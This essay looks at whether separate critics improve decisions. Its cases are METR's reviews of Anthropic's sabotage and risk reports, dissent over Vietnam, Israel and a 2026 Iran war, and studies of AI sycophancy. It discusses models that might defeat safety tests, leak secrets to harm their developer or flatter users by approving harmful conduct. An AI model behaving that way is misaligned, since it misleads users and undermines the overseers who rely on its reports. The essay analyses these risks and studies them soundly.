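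This argument resembles the claim that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. It is stronger here because both organisations stated it openly and combined it with tests, whereas the Nimrod's reviewers apparently let it replace the analysis. But it will get weaker with every model that is much more capable than the last, and Anthropic expected that its models might fairly soon be able to deliberately defeat many of its tests and safeguards.

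### What the first review changed

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic fixed some problems in its report between drafts, but METR also added new issues, so the totals don't show how many Anthropic fixed. METR's feedback improved the report before publication, so the published review is milder than it would have been, and the public can't compare the drafts.

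Anthropic said that it had moved away from putting pressure on written reasoning when training two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and that working with METR had sped up some of these changes. Because the review also affected how the company trains its models, it was an effective challenge by the bank supervisors' standard.

Neither critic could stop publication or force the authors to agree. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they didn't endorse every concern and that more time might have resolved some disagreements, but they preferred to publish than wait for consensus. Publishing both reviews alongside the report was a reasonable substitute for consensus, since readers could see what was still in dispute.

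Anthropic had some control over METR's review, which it checked before publication because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. METR says that Anthropic changed nothing and that both sides understood the check as a way to protect confidential information, not to approve the conclusions. METR also judged that Anthropic had good reasons for removing text from the public report. Informal pressure may matter more. An evaluator that cannot demand access depends on the company to invite it back, and could soften its criticism for that reason without being asked.

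### The 2026 reports

METR's later reviews suggest that it wasn't too worried about being invited back. The first of these covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11, 2026. METR had the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026). The process took about a month, much less time than in 2025.

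Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions on March 12. The public version hadn't been updated yet, so METR promised another review if the final text differed in any way that affected its opinion. This precaution is useful because a developer could otherwise get a favourable review of one document and publish another.

METR then reviewed part of a broader risk report, also from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. This time, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. That judgment comes from the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which anticipated changes that Anthropic planned to make.

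Opus 4.6 could have been as harmless as Anthropic believed even if the report didn't adequately support that conclusion, just as the acquisition might be a good idea despite a poor paper. But such documents exist so that other people don't have to take the builder's word, and METR was saying that they still would have to. METR published these reviews on May 8, almost three months after Anthropic's first report on the model, which is too late for a critic who is supposed to influence a release.

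Anthropic's reports also differ in a way that a reviewer could easily miss. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that, of the routes to catastrophe it considered, it was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm its developer. A later report lists eight routes instead of nine and omits leaks. There is a decent reason to drop this route, since Anthropic had also described it as the furthest removed from actual catastrophe, and the later report's section on other routes may cover it. Still, Leveson's worry is about changes of this kind, and an outside team writing a risk case would have good reason to ask about it.

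Anthropic published its next report on August 14, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (those whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions) from very low to low. It also disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, and that it had an internal model it didn't plan to release.

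These disclosures are embarrassing for Anthropic, so a builder's report isn't necessarily promotional. But the filters had been off for most of a year, and readers depended on Anthropic both to notice the problem and to tell them about it.

The change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic said it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a probability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which draws on a review of a similar argument by Google DeepMind, recommends that developers give reviewers numerical targets and an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. It also argues that if an objection stays unresolved, the safety case is incomplete and can't support a decision to deploy unless the developer estimates how much risk the objection leaves and explains why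 that risk is acceptable.

Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to put a number on each of METR's three significant objections in 2025. The numbers would have been rough guesses, and a precise-looking guess can mislead people too. But if a guess rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, a critic could dispute the figures, and the decider would learn more than from a change of adjective.

### Who can require a review

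In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes rules for external review that cover how reviewers are chosen, what access they get, and what they should examine. The revision also moved Anthropic away from promising to pause development on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the revision's lead author, argues that the earlier policy had given people the wrong impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause whatever its competitors did.

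Outside critics therefore got a more formal role just as the policy became less strict about what should happen after bad news. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also thinks it's better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. I agree, but without that commitment an outside reviewer has less to appeal to.

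In April 2026, Anthropic gave some power over reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, the Trust can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers the company selects. This is better than letting the builder choose its critic alone, because the Trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company. But these powers don't let the Trust decide whether Anthropic may release a model.

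The Trust also has to use them. It had not requested a review of the August report, and the blogger thezvi (2026) thought in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should request one next time at the latest. The August report would have been a good occasion, since Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk and METR had found part of the previous report unconvincing.

METR has meanwhile tried giving companies less control over the result. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI developers' internal use of their own models, and the participating companies had no right to approve what METR published. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements but warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The companies took part voluntarily, so one that expects a bad result can presumably stay out.

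In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the laboratory. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could ask questions like METR's while the company is still training a model, instead of three months after its release. But evaluators who work with the builders every day may come to share their assumptions, as QinetiQ seems to have done even without being embedded. They would also need protection if the company tried to remove them, much as JPMorgan's directors wanted a say in the firing of the bank's chief risk officer.

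Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A chief executive should find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to a board committee than one who reports to her. However, a company can still overrule the auditor and release the model.

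OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September, according to Reuters. A law could settle the questions that the voluntary arrangements leave to the companies. It could have a regulator choose the reviewer, charge developers a fee for the review, and set the earliest date the model may be released. Without waiting for a law, an AI laboratory could make its reviewers' approval a condition of release, as JPMorgan did for its risk models. It would then have to make sure that its reviewers felt able to refuse, which JPMorgan's did not.

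## Critics inside government: Vietnam, Israel in 2023 and the 2026 Iran war

Critics of a war usually have less formal power than a bank's model reviewers, because no rule requires their approval. A president can listen to an adviser's objections and go ahead anyway. In the Vietnam, Israel and Iran cases, critics still got their warnings to people who could have acted on them.

### George Ball and Vietnam

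George Ball, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, opposed sending American troops to fight in South Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a long memo that questioned the assumptions behind the policy, and gave it to the secretaries of state and defence and the national security adviser. It didn't persuade them. President Lyndon Johnson saw the memo only about four months later, when an aide passed it on. By then Johnson had approved regular bombing of North Vietnam.

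The largest decision came in July 1965. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had built the case for a big increase in troops. At a meeting on 21 July, Johnson asked for objections, questioned Ball closely and gave him time that afternoon to present an alternative, cutting American losses. Ball said he doubted that the United States could win, but that he would be committed if the president went ahead. A week later Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 troops to 125,000, with more to follow.

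Four days before that meeting, McNamara's deputy had cabled him that Johnson currently intended to approve the plan. Johnson could still have changed his mind, and his questions to Ball seem to have been serious. But Ball was arguing against a decision Johnson had more or less made.

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House, called what happened to Ball the domestication of dissenters. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked for his opinion from time to time, but the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had listened. Thomson included himself among the domesticated, since he had enjoyed it when his boss called him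 his "favorite dove".

He also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials stay quiet on one issue to keep their influence on the next. Ball didn't stay quiet, but his promise to support the decision may have had a similar effect, because Johnson knew that Ball wouldn't publicly resign if overruled.

Ball later objected to being called the devil's advocate. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard about Ball's opposition would think it was an exercise, and that it annoyed him when academics believed this. Ball's dissent was authentic, but the president made it look assigned. Nemeth's experiments suggest that appearing assigned can be enough to weaken an objection.

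Thomson's essay can't show that Ball would have done better without the role. Most of Johnson's senior advisers favoured escalation, and Johnson feared the political cost of losing South Vietnam. Thomson acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had stayed silent or left earlier.

### Betts on the permanent devil's advocate

Ball got his role by accident, but a government could also create a permanent one. The political scientist Richard Betts was sceptical of doing so in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that in famous intelligence failures, the crucial mistakes were most often made by the leaders who used the intelligence, not the people who collected or analysed it. A permanent devil's advocate would not change those leaders. People would come to treat the advocate's objections as a ritual, or discount them after repeated false alarms.

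The second problem can arise even when everyone reasons well. Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack comes in one month out of 200, and that a warning unit raises the alarm in 90% of those months and in 10% of the others. An attack would then follow only about 4% of its alarms, so a general who has already heard twenty false alarms would be right to expect the next one to be false too.

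But an attack is still almost nine times as likely as usual after an alarm. That can justify a cheap precaution, such as moving another battalion to the border, even if it doesn't justify calling up the reserves. A permanent critic might therefore keep more influence by proposing a precaution and stating its cost with each warning, instead of asking leaders to accept that the main assessment is wrong.

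### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel has tried using a permanent critic for about half a century. In 1973 its military intelligence chiefs believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Israel had mobilised some forces that spring for an attack that never came, and the false alarm made it easier to dismiss later warnings before Egypt and Syria attacked in October.

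Israeli Military Intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments after an official inquiry by the Agranat Commission. Israelis know the unit as *Ifcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be so". A colonel runs it and reports directly to the head of Military Intelligence, not to the head of the research department whose work the unit criticises. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research department, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's papers also go to all the major decision-makers.

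This gave the unit better access than Ball had in 1964, when his colleagues kept his memo from the president. But it had no power to change a deployment, and its record gave readers a reason to discount its assessments. In 2008 its head said the contrary assessment had not often turned out to be correct. One exception was Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000. The main assessments predicted catastrophe in the north, while the unit expected Hezbollah to keep the border quiet, which it mostly did until 2006. A low success rate is normal for a unit that examines unlikely scenarios, but it fits Betts's worry about crying wolf.

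The Times of Israel reported in January 2024 that the unit's head had tried repeatedly to warn of a possible attack by Hamas. He wrote to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the political leadership on 21 and 26 September 2023. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people.

It is much less clear who responded. Prime Minister Binyamin Netanyahu wrote in a social media post that October that nobody had ever warned him of Hamas's intention to go to war, and that all the security chiefs had considered Hamas deterred. He deleted the post and apologised. His claim and the report about the letters could both be true if the letters didn't reach him, or if they said an attack was possible but not that Hamas had decided on one. A general warning would have justified more guards on the border, and a warning of a mass invasion far more, but in either case the army left the border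 thinly defended.

The army's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that its intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas didn't want a full-scale war and couldn't carry one out. The officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion and judged it unrealistic. These findings explain why a contrary letter might have had little effect, although the army was investigating itself and did not examine the political leadership.

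Authentic dissent failed too. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the invasion plan. A colonel responsible for the Gaza border praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. She had specific evidence and no duty to object, so Betts's criticisms of permanent devil's advocates don't apply to her. The devil's advocate's official role was therefore probably not the main obstacle. The people reading both warnings believed Hamas was deterred, and they could interpret an exercise as mere practice.

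### The decision to attack Iran

In the Iran case, several critics were far closer to the decider. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how Donald Trump decided to join Israel in attacking Iran. Netanyahu was the main builder of the case for attacking. On 11 February he told Trump and a few advisers that an attack could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme within weeks. He said Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the world's oil, and that bombing could help Iranians overthrow the regime. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

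American intelligence analysts checked this overnight and divided it into four aims. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbours. They considered the other two aims, a popular uprising and a new secular government, detached from reality. CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump that the regime-change scenarios were "farcical".

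This criticism met most of the standards for good criticism in the earlier experiments. The analysts were free to agree, examined each claim separately and reported before the president gave an order. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem" and stayed interested in the first two aims.

At the final meeting on 26 February, he asked everyone for an opinion. The table also includes doubts that advisers had expressed earlier.

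| Adviser | Main doubts before the war | Position at the final meeting |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice-president | Regional chaos, casualties, Hormuz, weapons stocks | A bad idea, but he would support it |
| Dan Caine, top military officer | Hormuz, weapons stocks | No recommendation |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | Regime change | No recommendation |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Regime change; preferred economic pressure | Wrong for regime change, achievable for destroying missiles |
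| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Another Middle East war, petrol prices | Go ahead if national security required it |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | None reported | In favour |

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wasn't there. But Trump had consulted her days before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Ynetnews' *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). She warned that killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government to power, and that Iran would probably move to close the strait and strike American forces.

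Trump gave the order on 27 February and the attack began the next day. He had said the war would be over within six weeks. Almost nine months later, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Khamenei's son was leading Iran, which was still striking American forces and the few tankers that tried to use the strait.

### Permission capture

*When Warning Loses to Permission*, a 2026 Just Security analysis, calls this "permission capture". Rigorous intelligence can reach the president and still lose influence because he values people who permit action over those who complicate it. The people around him then learn to supply permission. The analysis distinguishes this from groupthink, since the advisers didn't all agree, and from an intelligence failure, since the analysts did their job.

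Some of the administration's reasons for acting had little to do with flattery. Trump told the final meeting that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon or be able to fire missiles at Israel and across the region. Netanyahu had argued that waiting was riskier than attacking, and the Americans knew that Iran could build missiles faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors. Iran had refused an offer of free nuclear fuel from Trump's negotiators, who told him a deal would take months. New intelligence showed that Khamenei and other leaders were about to meet above ground, a chance that might not come again. The Nightly's *All the President’s men* quotes Trump's press secretary praising a "courageous decision" to confront a threat that earlier presidents had avoided.

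On this view, Trump made a judgement under uncertainty that turned out badly. Just Security rejects this, because most senior security officials had dismissed regime change through force without hedging. But Trump had said his decision didn't depend on regime change, and the same analysts thought the two more limited aims were achievable, so their report gave him some grounds to go ahead as well as a warning. A war to destroy missiles could have been a defensible gamble even if a popular uprising was unrealistic.

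I find the reporting on Hormuz more damaging to Trump's case. He dismissed a credible warning that Iran might block the strait because he assumed the regime would capitulate first. The analysts had rejected a similar claim in Netanyahu's pitch. Several advisers also said that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting. This supports Just Security's diagnosis better than the fact that he overruled people.

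The critics made it easier for Trump. Vance, like Ball, objected and promised his support at the same time. Caine listed risks but thought it wasn't his job to say whether to attack. A general has good reasons to leave that choice to an elected president, but Trump sometimes confused Caine's tactical remarks with strategic advice. When Caine warned about one difficulty and then mentioned a nearly unlimited supply of precision-guided bombs, Trump seemed to think the second point cancelled the first. Caine could have corrected him without recommending for or against war.

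Gregory Treverton, a former National Security Council staff member, instead argues in *How the National Security Council typically functions* that the intelligence community was seemingly sidelined. Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) similarly describes a reduced council with fewer experts and less structured planning between departments. The reporting on the February meetings shows that intelligence did reach Trump, but the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage an oil crisis, took no part. A warning about Hormuz might have been harder to dismiss if someone had also presented a plan for closure and its cost.

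This account rests largely on anonymous officials, who have an interest in being remembered as sceptics of a war that went badly. The war's outcome can't settle the question either. Trump had captured Venezuela's leader in January without losing any American lives, and his advisers had seen other risks turn out well. They deferred to him partly because of that record, which is a more reasonable motive than fear, though a successful raid is weak evidence of how a state will fight for its survival.

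### Did sycophantic AI help cause the war?

Some writers blame AI for the optimism. In *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, published three weeks into the war on the website House of Saud, Mohammed Omar claimed that AI simulations had projected rapid regime collapse and that AI models had forecast securing the strait in 12 hours. Dawn's *Costly reliance* attributes the failed predictions to sycophancy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more careful, writing in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* only that it is not difficult to imagine some Pentagon leaders succumbing to flattery from a chatbot. He gives no evidence that any did, and calls his post a hot take.

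The military's use of AI to find and strike targets is much better documented. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, then ranks targets and suggests which unit and weapon to use. The system included Anthropic's Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, confirmed that his forces used several AI tools to sift data. According to a Council on Foreign Relations panel, he said at another point that humans made the final strike decisions. His spokesman told Bloomberg much the same (*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, Manson, 2026).

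Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, comes closer to describing strategic use, relaying the Wall Street Journal's finding that the command used Claude for intelligence assessments and "simulating battle scenarios" as well as targeting. But this finding concerns use during the strikes, and the command could simulate an attack on a missile base without anyone asking Claude whether Iran would surrender.

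AI may also have encouraged the war by making it look easy. Craig Jones, a scholar who studies targeting, told Fortune that strikes of this speed and scale would have been almost impossible without AI. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had conflated speed and scale with victory. If so, an accurate targeting system could have encouraged the war even if its output never endorsed anyone's views.

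Errors in the war aren't necessarily AI errors. On the first day, a missile hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that the most likely cause was outdated intelligence maps that still showed a military site, and that the role of AI is unclear. Sycophancy would be a poor explanation anyway, since a map can be out of date without any user's opinion influencing it.

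The decision itself has a sufficient human explanation. Netanyahu supplied the forecast of quick success, Trump found it attractive, and American analysts told him which parts were false. If those analysts used AI that night, it didn't stop them from contradicting him. To show that sycophancy mattered, investigators would need:

- the questions that officials put to AI systems before 27 February, with the answers and the versions of the models;
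- evidence that the answers reached Trump or someone who advised him, and changed what that person said;
- the same questions asked again in neutral and opposing wording, to see whether the forecasts followed the user's view.

The last item matters because a forecast can be too optimistic for other reasons, such as bad data about Iran's missiles. None of this evidence is public, and CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* notes that the Pentagon hasn't said exactly how it deploys its AI tools. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This suggests the Pentagon is willing to tolerate unreliable systems, but it isn't evidence that one of them gave bad advice about Iran.

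An informal test offers weak evidence the other way. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal describes asking Claude for the memo a national security adviser might have written, using only material available by 26 February. Claude estimated a 10–15% chance of rapid political collapse, a 40–50% chance of a prolonged regional war, and a 35–45% chance of a stalemate with hardliners in control. It also predicted that Iran would quickly close the strait.

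De Waal checked the dates of its sources, but he wrote the request after the war had begun and specifically asked for risks and ways Iran might retaliate, so even a sycophantic model would have given him risks. He would have learned more by also asking, in a separate session, for a memo written as if by an adviser who was sure the attack would succeed, and comparing the two probabilities of collapse.

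### Proposals for military AI that disagrees

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired army officers who work at the US Army's staff college, want the armed forces to build an AI "Chief Skeptic". In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), they propose that it use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them, looking for evidence that doesn't fit. The AI would also require a probability in place of phrases like "it's likely".

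Heuer's method could have helped test the belief that Iran would give in quickly. The table applies the method to three things American officials knew in February. The table's judgements are illustrative.

| Evidence | If Iran would soon give in | If Iran would fight for survival |
|---|---|---|
| A mild response to American bombing in June 2025 | Expected | Also plausible, since the regime's survival wasn't at stake |
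| Rejection of free nuclear fuel | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
| Recent protests inside Iran | Expected | Plausible, if the regime could suppress them |

The June bombing had strengthened Trump's impression that the war would be quick, but it hardly distinguishes between the two hypotheses. A system that pointed this out could also report when the evidence favoured the builder, so it would avoid part of Betts's objection to the permanent devil's advocate.

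Woolley and McConnell are too confident about what their AI would achieve. They write that a calculated probability of disaster would have made launching the space shuttle Challenger nearly indefensible, and that their AI would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They don't report testing it, and someone would still have to supply reliable data and take the answer seriously. In February 2026 the president already had analysts who separated the plausible aims from the implausible ones in one night. A Chief Skeptic would mostly have repeated their work. It might have helped Caine's staff more, by asking how likely Iran was to close the strait and what the plan was if it did.

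In *Digital Yes-Men*, Jonathan Kwik (2025), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that sycophancy in military AI would worsen officers' existing biases in the short term and lead their organisations to trust AI too much in the long term. Developers can reduce sycophancy by training the model further, but Kwik doubts that they can ever remove it completely. He therefore also recommends training users and adopting tools and procedures that limit the damage from any sycophancy that remains. The Asser Institute's 2025 summary cites DefGPT, a chatbot that the Dutch army is developing for wartime use, as an example of why this matters.

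His argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much training would help an army. The experiments by Dubois and colleagues suggest that training could start by teaching officers to ask the model "How might Iran respond?" instead of telling it that Iran will surrender. Tired officers may forget this, so an army could also have software remove the commander's opinion before the question reaches the model.

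Training probably matters most for the staff who prepare options, because they are likely to use these systems every day and a president may see only their summary. Training would also be easier to evaluate if armies kept their prompts. Just Security recommends that Congress receive a record of what the intelligence agencies assessed before a war, including dissents, gaps and levels of confidence. Adding the questions put to AI systems and the answers they gave would let investigators check future claims that a chatbot's output led a government into war.

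## How a decision-maker who wants agreement defeats a separate critic

Neutral questions and good records help a decision-maker who wants to know whether a plan will work much more than one who has already chosen and wants to hear that the choice is right. Many people seem to prefer advisers who agree with them, at least when the adviser is a chatbot.

### Evidence that people prefer agreement

Some of the strongest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11,587 prompts about things people had done or were thinking of doing to 11 AI models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They then calculated the share of approving answers among those that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's conduct.

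| What the prompts described | Approval by people | Average approval by the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday problems (3,027 requests for advice) | 39% | About 87% |
| Conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong (2,000 posts) | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful, deceitful or illegal actions (6,560 statements) | No comparison | 47% |

The 87% is inferred, because the researchers report only a difference of 48, apparently in percentage points, from the human rate. The human rate is 0% on the Reddit posts because the researchers picked only posts whose writers the community had condemned. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the study, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use chatbots in several roles, such as editor and assistant. But the choice of baseline probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since even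 the least sycophantic model approved far more often than people did, according to The Decoder.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or opposed them.

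When the chatbot had supported people in a real conflict, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants still rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher for quality, reported 6–9% more trust in the chatbot that wrote them, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

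Knowing that chatbots flatter people may not help much. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when told an AI had written it, but its agreement affected their judgement just as much. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* also reports that participants found the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots equally objective. An executive could therefore believe that chatbots generally flatter people and still mistake her own chatbot's praise for an impartial opinion.

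However, this doesn't quite show that participants wanted their conclusions confirmed whatever the evidence. Those who couldn't tell that a reply was slanted may have preferred it because they thought it was better advice. The opposing chatbot was also unpleasant. Its instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Preferring a friendlier chatbot to that one doesn't mean someone would reject a fair critic.

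*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people want agreement. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

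People may like such an adviser without following it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, and also more trustworthy and convincing. However, donations were about the same in all three groups.

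### Flattered chief executives

An executive also hears from people who want something from her. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied 451 chief executives of American companies with more than $100 million in sales and surveyed directors and other managers who dealt with them, of whom 3,135 replied. On average, each of these colleagues gave the chief executive an exaggerated compliment on a strategic question between three and four times a year, and overstated their agreement about as often.

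Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, meaning they rated their own judgement and leadership more highly than their peers did. When their companies performed badly, the overconfident ones were less likely to change strategy, and performance then tended to stay low. Henretty (2012), in *Mirror, mirror*, reports that highly flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs.

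The most important finding for a separate critic is that flattered chief executives received as much negative information as the others. They heard about poor results, new competitors and unhappy shareholders, and still kept their strategies. If the bad news hadn't reached them, a critic could have delivered it. It's much less clear what a critic adds when executives already know the bad news and explain it away.

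The study is observational, so something else may have caused both the flattery and the reluctance to change. The researchers controlled for many possibilities, including earlier performance and what colleagues really thought of the chief executive's ability. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was also modest, at 0.24, so differences in flattery account for about 6% of the differences in overconfidence.

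Park and colleagues also didn't show that these executives wanted flattery. High-status chief executives received more of it, but they weren't more likely to seek out the lower-status colleagues who had the most to gain from giving it. Some may have become overconfident because of how people treated them, without seeking praise.

### The argument from appetite

These findings support an objection to the whole idea of separating the builder from the critic:

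1. Separation supplies criticism.
2. Criticism matters only if the decider lets it count.
3. A decider who wants agreement controls how much it counts.

Separating the critic from the builder would then be least useful to the decision-makers who need it most. This is mostly true of a chief executive who runs her own chatbot. It's less convincing when a board appoints the critic and receives the report directly, because she then controls much less.

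Criticism can also matter before it reaches a decider. A builder who expects a hostile reader may check the retention figures first. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its sabotage report, even though METR couldn't stop publication. A separate critic can therefore still be useful, but a company should ask which parts of the process the decider controls, since she can use each of them to weaken the criticism.

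### Weakening the critic before the report

The executive can start by choosing who criticises her. A friend or a junior colleague is likely to be gentler than a former competitor, and chief executives of struggling firms tend to seek more advice from friends and less from acquaintances. Choosing an AI critic takes even less effort, because she can try three and keep the one that is easiest to talk to, as most participants did in the experiment with three chatbots.

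She can also appoint an excellent critic but ask only a narrow question. An adviser asked to check only the valuation may correctly report that it contains no errors. The directors then read that an independent review found no problems, although nobody examined whether the company should buy anything at all. Cheng and colleagues found a similar omission in sycophantic replies, which were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict.

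An objection can also come too late. Once the executive has told investors about the deal, abandoning it would damage her credibility, and an objection that might have changed her mind before the announcement would now embarrass her. George Ball's hearing on Vietnam similarly came too late. A late challenge could even strengthen the executive's commitment, through the bolstering that Nemeth observed.

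### Asking again

If the report is unfavourable, the executive can ask for another or argue with the same chatbot until it gives way. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini* cites a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many AI models have learned the facts about climate change but quickly abandon them when users push back. In the reporter's own test, ChatGPT mostly kept to the scientific consensus, though it apologised for being "too defensive".

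However, she doesn't need the chatbot to give way, because its answers vary from one session to the next. The mediocre critic from the acquisition example gives a clean report on 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Before any review, the executive's plan has a 50% chance of being good. She runs the critic up to a fixed number of times, stops at the first clean report and shows the board only that report.

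| Maximum number of runs | Good plans that get a clean report | Bad plans that get a clean report | Chance that a plan with a clean report is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

In five runs, the critic has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of condemning a bad plan every time. The other 83% of bad plans get at least one clean report. A clean report then raises the chance that the plan is good from 50% to only 55%, but directors who think the critic ran once will put it at 73%.

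This assumes that the runs are independent, so that a bad plan has a 30% chance of a clean report each time. Real runs of one model on the same documents will often give the same answer. If they always did, the figure would stay at 73% however many times the executive ran the critic. For most chatbots, the figure is probably between 55% and 73%. It could be worse if the executive also rewords the request to favour the deal, since the critic then becomes more lenient with each attempt.

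A company can reasonably run a critic several times. If it fixes the number at five and accepts the majority verdict, a plan that passes has an 85% chance of being good, again assuming the runs are independent. Five runs therefore give the board more information than a single report, provided it sees all of them. If the critic finds a fatal flaw four times and then gives a clean report on the fifth run, someone who knows the whole sequence should put the chance that the plan is good at about 2%.

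The executive may not think she is cheating. If the first report is wrong about a contract, she has a good reason to request another. But if she looks for mistakes only in the reports she dislikes, she will find more reasons to replace those, and she will accept a favourable report with the same error. She can do the same with human advisers, consulting one after another until somebody approves.

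### Permission and overruling

An executive can use having held a review as an argument for the deal. The executive truthfully tells the board that a critic has tested the proposal, and the directors ask fewer questions as a result. This resembles Just Security's permission capture, but it doesn't require flattering advisers. The company might have been better off with no critic, because the directors would have known that checking the deal was up to them.

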